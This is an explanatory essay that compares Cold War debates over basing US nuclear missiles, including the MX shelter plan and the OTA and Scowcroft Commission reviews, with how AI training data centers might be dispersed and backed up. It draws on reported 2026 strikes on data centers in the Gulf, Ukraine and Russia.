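# Nuclear missile basing debates as a guide to dispersing AI computing sites

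## What a basing mode is, and how an AI training site compares

A basing mode is the way a military houses, moves and protects a weapon before using it. The term comes from American debates over nuclear forces from the 1960s to the early 1990s, mainly over intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), land-based missiles that can reach another continent in about half an hour. A missile can sit in a concrete-lined shaft, ride on a truck or a train, or hide among empty shelters, and the choice determines how easily an enemy could destroy it before launch. The data centers that train artificial intelligence (AI) models raise a similar question because they are few, very large and fixed in place. In 2026, Iranian missiles and drones struck several commercial data centers in the Gulf.

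### Why fixed silos came to look vulnerable

In 1980 the United States had about 1,000 ICBMs, 650 submarine-launched missiles and 350 B-52 bombers, according to the US Department of Defense's *ICBM Basing Options* (1980). Most of the ICBMs were Minuteman missiles, each in its own silo, a vertical shaft with concrete and steel walls and a heavy door level with the ground.

Only a very close hit would destroy a silo. A silo's hardness is the blast pressure it can survive, measured in pounds per square inch (psi). Analysts generally credited Minuteman silos with about 2,000 psi. Bunn and Tsipis (1983), in *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*, calculated that a half-megaton warhead, the nuclear explosive that a missile carries, produces that pressure out to roughly 300 meters. The warhead therefore had to land within about 300 meters of the silo after flying some 10,000 kilometers.

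Silos came to look vulnerable because missile guidance improved. Accuracy is usually measured by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the average point of impact within which half the warheads fall. If the shots scatter around the target in a bell-curve pattern, the chance that one lands within a distance R is 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²). American estimates put the CEP of the best Soviet missiles at 250 meters. With R at 300 meters, the formula gives 63%, the figure Bunn and Tsipis give for one perfectly reliable warhead against one silo. Halving the CEP to 125 meters would raise the chance to 98%. Doubling the explosive power instead would raise it to only about 80%, because the radius of a given blast pressure grows with the cube root of the explosive power.

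The other change was the MIRV (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle), which let one missile carry several warheads, each with its own target. The United States first developed MIRVs because Pentagon planners had more aim points than Minuteman missiles, according to CSIS's *The Case for Re-MIRVing America's ICBMs*. An aim point is a place an attacker must strike to be sure of destroying what may be there. Once the Soviet Union had MIRVs too, one Soviet missile could attack several American silos.

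Suppose the Soviet Union fires one SS-18, a heavy missile with ten warheads, at silos that each hold a ten-warhead American missile. It aims two warheads at each silo, so it attacks five. If every warhead worked, two would have an 86% chance of destroying a silo. At a more plausible reliability of 75%, the chance is 72%. On average, the Soviet Union therefore uses one missile and ten warheads to destroy 3.6 American missiles carrying 36 warheads.

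The result depends heavily on how many warheads each silo holds. If the silos held single-warhead missiles, the same attack would use ten warheads to destroy fewer than four. Against the Minuteman III, which carries three, it would destroy about eleven, close to an even trade. More warheads per silo favor the attacker, which is why Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV* describes multiple-warhead missiles as "lucrative targets" that could tempt either side to strike first in a crisis. The Air Force's planned new missile, the MX, carried ten warheads. Bunn and Tsipis calculated that if 100 of them went into existing silos, 200 Soviet warheads could destroy 770 American ones, even after allowing for things going wrong.

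In the fall of 1977 the Soviet Union began testing a much more accurate guidance system. Simple calculations then suggested that 2,000 warheads could destroy nearly 90% of the Minuteman force, and American strategists began to speak of a "window of vulnerability".

Bunn and Tsipis thought the fear exaggerated, and their reasons were mostly statistical. American estimates made cautious assumptions from the defender's side, while a Soviet planner would have had to be cautious in the opposite direction. Starting from the 72% figure, they changed one input at a time:

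| Change unfavorable to the attacker | Silos destroyed |
|---|---|
| None | 72% |
| CEP 10% larger than tests suggested | 66% |
| Reliability 10% lower | 67% |
| Effective yield 25% lower | 66% |
| Silos 20% harder than expected | 68% |
| Explosions of the first wave disrupt the second ("fratricide") | 65% |
| All of these together | 45% |

Even the 45% figure leaves out shared errors. If a planner has misjudged the position of a whole missile field, or the wind over it, every warhead aimed there misses in the same direction, and firing more warheads does not average out the error. No one could rehearse the attack, either. The Soviet Union flew most of its tests over 6,500 kilometers, while many wartime routes were 10,000 kilometers long, and no country had ever exposed a silo to a nuclear explosion.

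Evidence from Soviet archives later supported the doubters. Podvig, in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, found that US intelligence had substantially overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles. *In defense of silo-based ICBMs* (2021) estimates that the Soviet Union could have destroyed no more than about 20% of Minuteman silos in the 1970s, and could not realistically have hoped to destroy more than half until the 1980s. The same article defends MIRVs as weapons of retaliation, because a country that expects to lose nearly all its silos has good reason to want ten warheads on each surviving missile. The arithmetic in the ten-warhead example is therefore sound, but the numbers American planners used in the 1970s overstated Soviet capability.

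### What it meant for a missile force to survive

Planners needed a retaliatory force, meaning enough weapons still usable after an enemy's first strike to deter that strike, but they did not need every missile to survive. *MX Missile Basing* (1981), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on technical questions, calls a force survivable if an enemy could not feasibly destroy it in a first strike. Some basing modes aim to save the whole force, while others start with enough missiles to absorb losses. OTA compared the costs of several designs based on what each would need for 100 MX missiles to survive.

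Endurance is the ability to keep working for weeks or months after surviving an attack. It covers communications as well as missiles, since a missile that no order can reach is useless for retaliation. OTA found that missiles in shelters could last many months on low power, while missiles aboard aircraft might last five to eight hours, until the planes ran short of fuel and had no airfields left to land on.

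### What stands on an AI training site

Training a large AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers inside it as it processes data. Thousands of chips share the work and constantly exchange results, so the site operates almost as one machine. The buildings look like warehouses from outside and contain rows of racks holding graphics processing units (GPUs), most of them from Nvidia, or custom chips such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

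One AI rack can draw more than 100 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 15 for a rack of ordinary servers, Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars write for the Modern War Institute at West Point. High-voltage lines bring power to a substation, where transformers lower the voltage. Batteries and generators cover interruptions. Nearly all of the electricity ends up as heat, which the cooling plant has to remove; some larger data centers use up to five million gallons of water a day. Fiber-optic cables connect the racks to one another and the campus to the outside world.

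An AI training site consists mostly of ordinary industrial materials. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* estimates that a 100-megawatt AI site contains about 2,700 tons of copper and more than 50,000 tons of concrete and structural steel.

Operators and analysts usually state the size of a site as its IT power, the electrical capacity of the computing equipment alone. Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI, estimates it from satellite images, permits and company statements. Its other measure is the H100-equivalent, the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. The five largest sites in late November 2026 were:

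| Site | Owner | IT power (megawatts) | Computing capacity (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

One gigawatt is a thousand megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear power plant. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50% to these figures, so Colossus 2 would need between 1.5 and 1.9 gigawatts at full load. The five sites together account for about 28% of the IT power at the 99 data centers Epoch AI covers.

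The estimates are rough and go out of date quickly. The true value lies within a factor of 1.4 of the estimate about 80% of the time, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). That ranking, from early November, still had Colossus 2 in second place with 946 megawatts. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Microsoft's planned Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Operators also often split a data center among many jobs and customers, so a site's size does not show how much of it is training any one model.

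As targets, a campus and a missile field are laid out differently. Minuteman silos stood about eight kilometers apart so that one explosion could not destroy two of them. An attacker had to hit each one separately, so every extra aim point helped protect the force. Epoch AI, as a rule of thumb, counts buildings less than ten kilometers apart as a single data center. A campus also depends on local power, water and data lines, as Vogt and Kollars point out. Its substation and water supply are extra aim points that make it more vulnerable, because one hit on either may stop the work even if the computing halls are untouched.

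### What an attack destroys and what a copy saves

If a strike destroys a site's chips, buildings, transformers and cables, the owner has to buy and install new ones. Transformers may take the longest to replace. The Foreign Policy Research Institute gives delivery times of more than two years in one passage and more than four in another. A new site can go up faster if the equipment is at hand. Quartz (2026) reported a target of 12 months for Colossus 2 to reach gigawatt scale, the shortest among the sites it described.

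The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are files, and so is the code that runs the training. A developer can keep copies in another city or on another continent for little more than the price of storage. Training programs also save checkpoints, copies of the partly trained model, at intervals. If a recent checkpoint is stored elsewhere, a developer whose site is attacked loses the machines and the work done since that save, but not the whole run. Once training is complete, operators can run the model on computers elsewhere. Ukraine has protected wartime data in this way. When Russian missiles hit its command posts, it moved intelligence and targeting data to cloud systems and kept operating.

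Copied weights are useless without chips to run them, and a developer who wants to finish an interrupted run in reasonable time needs another cluster of similar size. Each copy also gives thieves another target. Still, a missile field has no equivalent of a checkpoint, because an air force cannot rebuild a destroyed missile from its blueprints in time to retaliate.

An ICBM also serves a different purpose from a training site, since it is meant to deter, ideally without ever being launched, while a training site runs every day to produce models for people to use. Governments may still come to see training sites as strategic targets. The proposed regime of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals threaten to sabotage a state's bid for AI dominance, assumes that they will.

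### Five ways to protect a target

How an attacker would destroy a target depends on what the attacker can know about it. The US Department of Defense reasoned in 1980 that an enemy would assign a warhead or two to a fixed target in a known place. If the target was soft and moving, the enemy could cover the whole area where it might be with explosions. If real targets were mixed with convincing decoys, the enemy would have to hit all the targets and all the decoys.

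A defender can make each of these jobs harder, most simply by building more targets than the attacker has weapons. Where that costs too much, the defender can hide a few valuable targets among many empty ones. Hardening shrinks the area in which a given explosion is fatal. By the Department's figures, a one-megaton blast destroys anything that fails at 1 psi across 441 square miles, but destroys a structure built for 1,000 psi only within 0.3 square miles. If a target keeps moving, the enemy's information about its position goes out of date. A force can also scatter on warning, as bombers do when they take off before the missiles land, but that works only if the warning arrives in time and is not a false alarm.

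For AI training, multiplying means spreading chips over more sites, and hiding means concealing which site runs the important job. Hardening would mean reinforcing or burying the data halls. A gigawatt campus cannot move, but smaller clusters might be able to, and an operator warned of an attack could send a checkpoint to another site and resume training there.

Missile planners could also shoot down the incoming warheads or launch their own missiles before the warheads arrived, though neither option fits under these headings. By the end of 1980 the Department had reviewed thirty designs, most of which relied on one or more of the five protections. The designs included missiles on dirigibles, in covered trenches and in orbit. Of the thirty, the Department recommended hiding the MX among 4,600 concrete shelters.

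## How the United States chose a base for the MX missile

The United States spent about twenty years looking for a safer way to deploy its land-based missiles, then put 50 new ones in existing silos. The search began in the mid-1960s, when engineers saw that better guidance would eventually put any fixed target at risk. According to the US Department of Defense, the problem first became urgent because of the Soviet SS-9, a missile that the department believed the Soviet Union had aimed at the control centers from which American crews launch Minuteman missiles.

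According to Medalia's 1981 report for the Congressional Research Service, *Assessing the Options for Preserving ICBM Survivability*, Congress stated in 1976 that the MX must be based on land and be able to survive there. Congress and the Defense Department no longer thought existing silos met that requirement. The Air Force considered several alternatives. One would have kept each missile in a long concrete tunnel a few feet underground. A later design combined the missile and its truck into a single vehicle that could move quickly between shelters.

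President Carter chose multiple protective shelters (MPS) in the fall of 1979. The Air Force would build 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah and hide 200 missiles among them. Congress first told the Defense Department to re-examine the alternatives, then approved the 4,600-shelter system in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1981. The Heritage Foundation's *Insuring Survivability* (1980) quotes Defense Secretary Harold Brown's forecast that within a year or two the Soviet Union could endanger most American silos with a fairly small part of its missile force.

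The Department's review of thirty designs, published in December 1980, was partly a defense of this choice. Officials graded every design on eleven criteria, but they measured cost and schedule against the shelter plan, and according to the preface, the review's purpose was to explain why the country had decided on shelters. Congress did not get a comparison from people with no plan to defend until OTA published its report in September 1981.

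### How OTA compared the options

OTA's staff started with every basing mode they could identify and kept the eleven that looked technically feasible and likely to survive a range of plausible Soviet threats. Six were versions of the shelter plan: Carter's design, vertical shelters, shelters grouped by valley, shelters split between two regions, shelters with a missile defense, and shelters for the older Minuteman III. The other five were silos with a missile defense, silos whose missiles would launch before the Soviet warheads landed, small submarines, surface ships, and aircraft.

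After closer analysis, OTA ruled out two of these. The Soviet Union could build a fleet to find and follow surface ships. OTA concluded that the share of ships being followed might swing widely from day to day, so the United States could never be sure how many missiles would survive. Defending silos would have required interceptors that found warheads in space by their heat, and an attacker could make lightweight decoys that looked equally warm. OTA also set aside missiles on trains, because of the risk of accidents and sabotage in peacetime, and missiles deep underground, because launching them might take several days.

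That left five possibilities, counting the plain shelter variants as one. OTA compared them on technical risk, survivability, endurance, military effectiveness, command links, arms control, institutional obstacles, effects on the surrounding region, cost, schedule and stability. The main results were:

| Criterion | Shelters | Shelters with missile defense | Silos, launch under attack | Small submarines | Aircraft on runway alert |
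|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival depends on | Secrecy and enough shelters | Hiding the defense as well as the missile | A presidential decision within minutes | No Soviet breakthrough in finding submarines | Prompt warning and immediate takeoff |
| Endurance | Many months | Doubtful after a second attack | None | 1 to 4 months | 5 to 8 hours if airfields are lost |
| Arms control | Could complicate later limits | Conflicts with the 1972 treaty on missile defenses | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible |
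| Regional impact | Severe | Severe | Almost none | Limited to the ports | Limited to the airfields |
| Cost to 2000, in billions of 1980 dollars | 43.5 | 10 to 15 more, against a larger threat | Perhaps 20 less than the others | 39 | About 40 |
| First missiles ready | 1986 or 1987 | Around 1990 | 1986 | 1988 at the earliest, more likely 1990 | Near the end of the 1980s |
| Stability | May invite a race between shelters and warheads | Fewer missiles needed, but may restart a race in defenses | Risk of accidental war | Good, barring a breakthrough | Tension in a crisis |

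The table omits command links because OTA found acceptable solutions for all five modes and no clear technical reason to prefer one. The modes also differed only slightly in military effectiveness. Land-based missiles would be the most accurate, but OTA thought submarines would be good enough for nearly every mission.

No mode ranked highest on every criterion, and OTA declined to recommend one. It saw the choice as largely a matter of how much weight to give each criterion. Someone who cared most about cost and speed would pick launch under attack, which needed only modified silos and better warning systems. But it would leave a president a few minutes to decide on nuclear war based on remote sensor reports, with no time to find out which targets the attacker had spared. Small submarines had low technical risk, and each would be hard to destroy from its first day at sea, but they had no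 sponsor. The Air Force opposed them, and Medalia reports that some believed the Navy saw them as a threat to its Trident submarine program.

OTA's staff acknowledged limits to their comparison. They did not ask whether the country needed the MX, and they largely accepted American intelligence on Soviet forces, including its overestimate of Soviet accuracy. A basing mode's ranking could also change with the assumed threat. If Soviet forces grew, the shelter plan would have to grow with them, while the cost of submarines or aircraft on runway alert would stay about the same.

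### Fixing the size before the threat was known

For each basing mode, OTA distinguished three dates: when the first missiles would be ready, when the last would be ready, and when the force could survive an attack by the Soviet forces of that time. The third date mattered most for closing the "window of vulnerability", and no mode could reach it much before 1990. The first MX missiles in shelters would have been no safer than Minutemen in silos, because an attacker with thousands of warheads could hit every shelter built so far. Submarines might arrive last but could still provide a survivable MX sooner than any other mode, because each boat's safety did not depend on how many others the Navy had finished.

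The size of the shelter system posed a harder problem. OTA extrapolated from the growth of Soviet forces in the 1970s and estimated that the Soviet Union could aim 6,000 to 7,000 warheads at the MX by 1990 and 11,000 to 12,000 by 1995. Against the projected 1990 force, 4,600 shelters would be too few, and the Air Force would need about 8,250 for 100 missiles to survive.

The Air Force planned to build roughly 100 shelters a month. At that pace, it would approach 8,250 in 1992, two years late, and by then the Soviet force might have grown again. The Air Force believed it could build 2,000 a year, or about 165 a month, if it spent another $400 million at the start on things such as cement factories. Building at that rate from 1986 would produce the required number in 1991, but the government would have to commit by 1983, or 1984 at the latest. OTA doubted that American intelligence would know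 reliably by then what the Soviet Union would field in 1990.

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) warned that building the smaller system first and expanding it if necessary would postpone survivability to the mid-1990s. Planners therefore had to choose between a larger system that might prove unnecessary and a smaller one that might protect almost nothing. OTA thought a system with half as many shelters as the attacker had warheads would be worth little more than ordinary silos.

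Each side's decisions also affected the other's. A slow American program might tempt the Soviet Union to add warheads to stay ahead, while a fast one might persuade it that the race was pointless. In the second case, the extra shelters would have deterred the buildup they were meant to withstand, but the United States would probably learn that they were no longer needed only after paying for them. OTA also raised the possibility that, because the accurate MX threatened Soviet silos, Soviet leaders might spend their money on protecting their own missiles instead of adding warheads.

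### Reagan's two plans

President Reagan had criticized the shelter plan during his campaign. In 1981 his defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, asked a panel under the physicist Charles Townes to recommend a base for the MX. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Charles H. Townes* (1987), Townes recalls telling Weinberger that studying basing made sense only as part of a review of all strategic weapons, and Weinberger agreed to widen the task.

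The panel objected to shelters on economic grounds. Townes explains in WGBH's *Problems Presented to Townes Commission* that even a missile defense would not solve this problem. Once an attacker found the defensive unit, he could destroy it first and then the shelters, and the United States would have to spend more on building than the Soviet Union spent on attacking. The panel recommended more research on defenses and further study of several other systems. Its options included two sea-based schemes and a patrol aircraft known as Big Bird, which Weinberger had apparently come to favor by late July, according to the Heritage Foundation's *MX Deployment*.

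No option had broad support. The Air Force and the armed services committees of Congress still wanted shelters, while Senator John Tower and some Air Force generals criticized the aircraft. In September the leading option was a smaller plan for 100 missiles in 1,000 shelters, although Medalia judged its chances of surviving a determined attack very poor.

On October 2, 1981, Reagan dropped the shelter plan. He proposed putting at least 100 MX missiles in strengthened Titan and Minuteman silos as a stopgap while studying three long-term options: aircraft on continuous patrol, missile defense and deep underground bases. The administration expected to choose among them in 1984. The strengthened silos would withstand 5,000 psi, up from 2,000. Brown, by then out of office, objected that Soviet warheads would land close enough to put the silos inside the craters. According to *The MX Basing Debate*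 (Medalia, 1981), the administration conceded that stronger silos would have limited effect but argued that they would make Soviet planners less certain.

Giving up shelters also removed the best use for the Army's low-altitude interceptors, the only missile defense that the United States could field quickly. They were meant to work alongside the shelters, where they would need to stop only the warheads heading for the few occupied ones. Around fixed silos, every warhead would threaten a missile, so an attacker could easily overwhelm the interceptors. The alternative, which would intercept warheads in space first, was still in early experiments. The aircraft option ran into trouble at once, when House and Senate negotiators agreed to use that year's defense bill to bar research on launching the MX from aircraft.

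Rather than wait until 1984, Reagan announced on November 22, 1982, that the missiles would go into 100 silos packed so closely together that the first Soviet explosions would destroy the warheads that followed. Newspapers ridiculed the plan as "dunce pack", and on December 7 the House voted 245 to 176 against funding MX production (Miller, 1983, *Leaning on Scowcroft*). Congress kept the engineering and flight-test money in the budget but withheld it until the administration produced a more credible basing plan.

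### The Scowcroft Commission's case for silos

Reagan responded on January 3, 1983, by appointing a bipartisan commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired Air Force general and former national security adviser. Former secretaries of defense and state from both parties advised it. In its April 6 report, the commission recommended putting 100 MX missiles into existing Minuteman silos, developing a small single-warhead missile for the 1990s, and seeking arms-control agreements that would favor such missiles (President's Commission on Strategic Forces, 1983).

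The commissioners argued that the problem had been framed badly. Planners had been trying to make one large missile, in one kind of base, survive an attack without any help from bombers or submarines, and under treaties that counted launchers. The Commission wrote that so many conditions at once had made the problem "virtually insoluble". It did not claim that silos were safe, and thought that fixed targets of any kind might not remain reasonably survivable beyond the end of the century.

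The Commission's main argument was that timing would make it hard for the Soviet Union to destroy both the American bombers and the missiles in their silos. Soviet submarines close to the American coast could hit bomber bases much sooner than missiles from the Soviet Union could reach the silos. If Soviet planners held back the submarine missiles so that both sets of explosions happened together, the bombers would take off as soon as the United States detected the first ICBM launch. If they fired everything at once, they would destroy more bombers, but the bomber bases would be hit more than a quarter of an hour before warheads reached the silos. Soviet planners could not count on the United States leaving its missiles in the ground during that interval.

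The Commission insisted that this would be neither launch on warning nor launch under attack, because nuclear weapons would already have exploded on American soil. That removes the danger of a false alarm, the worst feature of the launch option in OTA's comparison. A president would still have to act in haste, with perhaps fifteen minutes to learn the extent of the attack and answer it. The Commission also acknowledged that its argument does not cover an attack on the missile fields alone, with no early explosions at bomber bases. For that case it relied on the other American forces and on the many things that could go wrong for the attacker.

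The Commission's remaining reasons had little to do with whether the missiles would survive an attack. It argued that the United States could not match the Soviet ability to destroy hardened military targets quickly, and that the MX would narrow the gap. Soviet negotiators would have no reason to give up their large missiles if Washington cancelled its only new ICBM. Four presidents had called the missile important, and the government had already spent over $5 billion on it, so cancelling it would suggest weak resolve. Silos were also cheaper. Over five years, the Commission's whole program, including early work on the small missile, would cost $19.9 billion in 1982 dollars, compared with $22.9 billion for the closely spaced plan.

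Miller, of Harvard's Center for Science and International Affairs, answered each of these points. He argued that the Commission wanted ICBMs as insurance against a Soviet breakthrough in finding submarines, yet it expected submarines to stay safe for a long time, and the existing Minutemen already provided that insurance. Land-based missiles did complicate a Soviet attack, but this was a reason to have ICBMs in general rather than the MX in particular. The bargaining argument was impossible to disprove, but 100 MX missiles would hardly balance more than 600 large Soviet ones. One could defend any weapon in development as a show of resolve. Miller also pointed out that the MX would replace fairly new Minuteman IIIs while older Minuteman IIs stayed in service, which made it an odd way to modernize an aging force.

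Miller's sharpest point was that if silos were as vulnerable as Reagan had claimed for years, the plan would put a high-value target where the Soviet Union could easily hit it. The ten warheads on each MX made this worse. Miller nevertheless credited the Commission with putting the vulnerability problem into reasonable perspective.

Most of Miller's objections hold. The timing argument is a good reason to keep land-based missiles and to worry less about their silos, but it doesn't show that those silos should hold ten-warhead missiles. The Commission's package was also a political bargain, and as a bargain it worked. About thirty House members had to change their votes, and the package offered something to supporters of the MX, a small missile and arms control. The Heritage Foundation's *One Cheer for the Scowcroft Commission* (1983) welcomed the small missile, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's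 *Abiding Realities and Strategic Needs* (1983) saw a strong chance that the Commission had produced a workable consensus.

Reagan endorsed the plan on April 19, 1983, and named the silos near Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming as the site. Congress later limited the deployment to 50 missiles, which the Air Force installed between 1986 and 1988. In late 1986 Reagan also approved a rail garrison, in which 25 trains, each carrying two missiles, would wait at air bases and move onto the national rail network in a crisis. President George H. W. Bush ended that program in September 1991, before any train entered service, so the missiles in Wyoming never got the more survivable base that Congress had asked for in 1976.

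### Lead times for computing sites

Companies planning AI training sites in 2026 must also commit to a site before they know the threat to it, though the gap is shorter. The government would have had to decide in 1983 how many shelters it needed in 1990. The fastest gigawatt campus has a target build time of about 12 months, and transformers may take two to four years to arrive. A developer that orders equipment now is therefore choosing how exposed its computing will be in 2028 or later, without knowing who might want to attack it or with what weapons.

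The computing capacity a developer has to protect is also changing quickly. If the largest site's capacity kept doubling every seven months through a two-year wait for transformers, it would grow about elevenfold, and a backup site sized for today's training runs would be far too small. The trend may well slow, since Microsoft's planned Wisconsin campus for 2028 would draw less than twice the power of the largest site today. A backup plan still needs to keep up with the size of future training runs, much as the shelter plan had to keep up with Soviet warheads.

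The MX shelters would have been of little use until the Air Force had built thousands, but a second AI training site is useful as soon as it can take over a run from the first. Extra sites resemble the submarines OTA considered in that respect, and a company can add them one at a time as the threat becomes clearer. This advantage holds only if each site is large enough to continue the run alone. Many small sites that all have to work together could give an attacker more ways to stop the run.

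OTA warned that adding missile defense to the shelters later would cost more and carry more risk unless engineers had allowed for it in the original design, because the missiles, decoys and defensive units all had to look alike. For a campus, the features to settle early are probably the distance between buildings, separate power feeds and high-capacity fiber to other sites. A company cannot change the spacing once its data halls are built, though it can still buy spare transformers later if it accepts a long wait.

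The MX case also shows how strongly existing sites can attract new investment. The silos were ready, cheaper than the alternatives and did not provoke the fight over land that shelters had. An AI company in a hurry has similar reasons to expand a campus that already has power, permits and staff, even if a separate site would be safer. OTA could at least compare the options for a single buyer, the federal government, but private developers choose their own sites, and each has reason to give more weight to speed and the price of electricity than to the risk of an attack that may never happen.

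## What the 2026 attacks on data centers showed

Before 2026, the people who protected data centers worried mainly about intruders and broken equipment. Doug Madory of the cybersecurity company Infoblox doubts that anyone had foreseen air attacks as a cause of outages. He expects 2026 to count as the first year in which drones routinely destroyed data centers (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*). The attacks came in two wars. Iran struck sites in the Gulf from March, and Russia and Ukraine struck each other's sites in the autumn.

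### Iran's strikes in the Gulf

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American bases. On March 1, Iranian Shahed drones, which explode on impact, hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*.

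*Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*, from 404 Media, quotes AWS status messages on how the first site stopped working. Objects struck the building and started a fire, and the fire department shut off both the outside power and the backup generators while it fought the flames. AWS had to wait for permission to turn the electricity back on, and expected to need several more hours to reconnect the site.

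Nearly 36 hours after first reporting trouble, AWS confirmed that drones were responsible, according to The Stack. AWS listed structural damage, interrupted power and, at some sites, water damage from firefighting.

AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, clusters of one or more data centers that are meant to fail independently. The zones in a region are physically separate but within 100 kilometers of one another, according to *Iran’s revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (Chan, 2026). The drones badly impaired two of the three zones in the UAE. The third kept running, although some of its services were affected because they depended on the other two, according to the AWS status text in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident*. Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the outages affected banks and payment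 companies.

On March 31 Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) threatened 18 technology companies, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026). The list included Microsoft, Google, Apple, Nvidia, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi AI company G42, as MEA Tech Watch's *Iran strikes Batelco headquarters in Bahrain* records. Vogt and Kollars, writing for the Modern War Institute, place the list after the attack on Oracle, but the list came first.

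A second strike in Bahrain followed on April 1. According to *AWS Bahrain facility struck for second time* (MEA Tech Watch, 2026), the Interior Ministry confirmed a fire at the premises of a company it did not name, which the Financial Times identified as AWS. *Iran Hits Bahrain Site Hosting Amazon Web Services* (Kanchwala, 2026) cites local reports that missiles hit the headquarters of the telephone company Batelco, which also houses AWS equipment.

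The evidence for a strike on an Oracle data center is much weaker. The IRGC claimed on April 2 that it had hit one in Dubai. Emirati officials dismissed reports of attempted strikes that week as fake news, then said on April 4 that debris from an intercepted projectile had fallen on Oracle's building. They called it a "minor incident", according to News Arena India's *Intercepted drone debris strikes Oracle office in Dubai* (2026). Both sides had a motive to slant their accounts. Vogt and Kollars count the incident as damage to a data center, but the officials mentioned only the facade of a building in Dubai Internet City, a business district.

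On July 21 the IRGC claimed to have destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Neither Amazon nor Bahrain confirmed the claim. AWS's status page listed no new damage, and the region was already down, according to BTW Media's *IRGC claims cruise missiles destroyed AWS Bahrain infrastructure*.

### What AWS customers lost and kept

In Bahrain, AWS lost one zone in March and a second in April, and the second loss took the whole region offline. After the first loss, AWS advised customers to move their work to other regions, and most did so before the region failed. On September 15 the company announced that it had exhausted every option for recovering what remained, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

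Customers permanently lost everything they kept only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the three UAE zones. AWS had expected to reconnect that UAE zone, the first one hit on March 1, within hours. In September, it was still working on the other two UAE zones, including the one that had run normally in March. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reported that AWS promised news on the UAE in the coming months and on Bahrain in early 2027.

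AWS said the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". These services spread work and data over several availability zones so that customers can lose one without losing everything. This protects against a flood or an electrical fire, which is unlikely to reach two sites dozens of kilometers apart. It protects much less against an enemy who attacks a second zone because the first is already down.

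Customers who had backups elsewhere, or could still copy their data out, restarted in other regions. AWS said this was true of "most customers", so it is unclear how many lost data permanently. An AI developer that kept its only spare checkpoint in a neighboring zone would have run the same risk of permanent data loss.

### Russia and Ukraine

In about two weeks from September 23, Russian strikes damaged or destroyed data centers belonging to at least eight Ukrainian companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*. Russia's defense ministry has named some of its targets, and CNews' *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026) lists the De Novo, New-Telco and United DC sites in Kyiv, followed by sites of Vodafone and Omega Telecom at the end of September and one used by UkrSibbank in early October. The ministry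 said the sites processed intelligence or carried communications for Ukraine's armed forces and secret services. CNews gives no other evidence of the sites' military role.

MiroHost, a Ukrainian hosting company, lost its Kyiv data center on September 23, but the loss affected only about one in twenty customers. The company had reserved computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia in case of an attack. Its president, Oleksandr Olshansky, told Stokel-Walker that when he arrived, black smoke was rising and police had sealed off the block. His employees had been sheltering elsewhere.

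Ukraine retaliated in October with drone strikes on Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, and on Sberbank, its largest bank. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian drones reportedly hit Sberbank data center in Russia* dates the four strikes, while UA.News' *Three Data Centers in One Week* (2026) and The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia’s largest Sberbank data center* describe most of the damage:

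| Date | Site | What stood there | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 8 | Yandex, Sasovo | Tens of thousands of servers and two of Yandex's three supercomputers | Fire; the whole site stopped |
| October 9 | Yandex, Kaluga | A large cloud campus | Several modules stopped |
| October 11 | Yandex, Vladimir | The third supercomputer | The whole site stopped; more than 80 cloud services had problems |
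| October 14 | Sberbank, Balakovo | An unfinished center for about 120,000 servers | Damage to the building visible in photographs; the bank reported normal service |

Yandex has five data centers, four in Russia and one in Finland, according to UNN's *An attack by Ukrainian drones shut down two of Yandex's data centers*, so Ukraine hit all but one of the Russian sites in four days. After the Sasovo fire, Yandex advised cloud customers to switch to its other zones, but three days later the strike on Vladimir cut power to one of them. Mediasat's *Ukrainian drones strike a Russian bank’s data center for the first time* (2026) reported that rebuilding could take up to six months if no further attacks follow.

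Yandex's Sasovo data center stands on the grounds of Sasta, a machine-tool maker that supplies Russia's defense industry, and at first it was unclear whether Ukraine had aimed at the data center or the factory. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy then described the strike as a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian infrastructure. Attacks on two more Yandex sites within three days make it unlikely that the data center was hit by accident.

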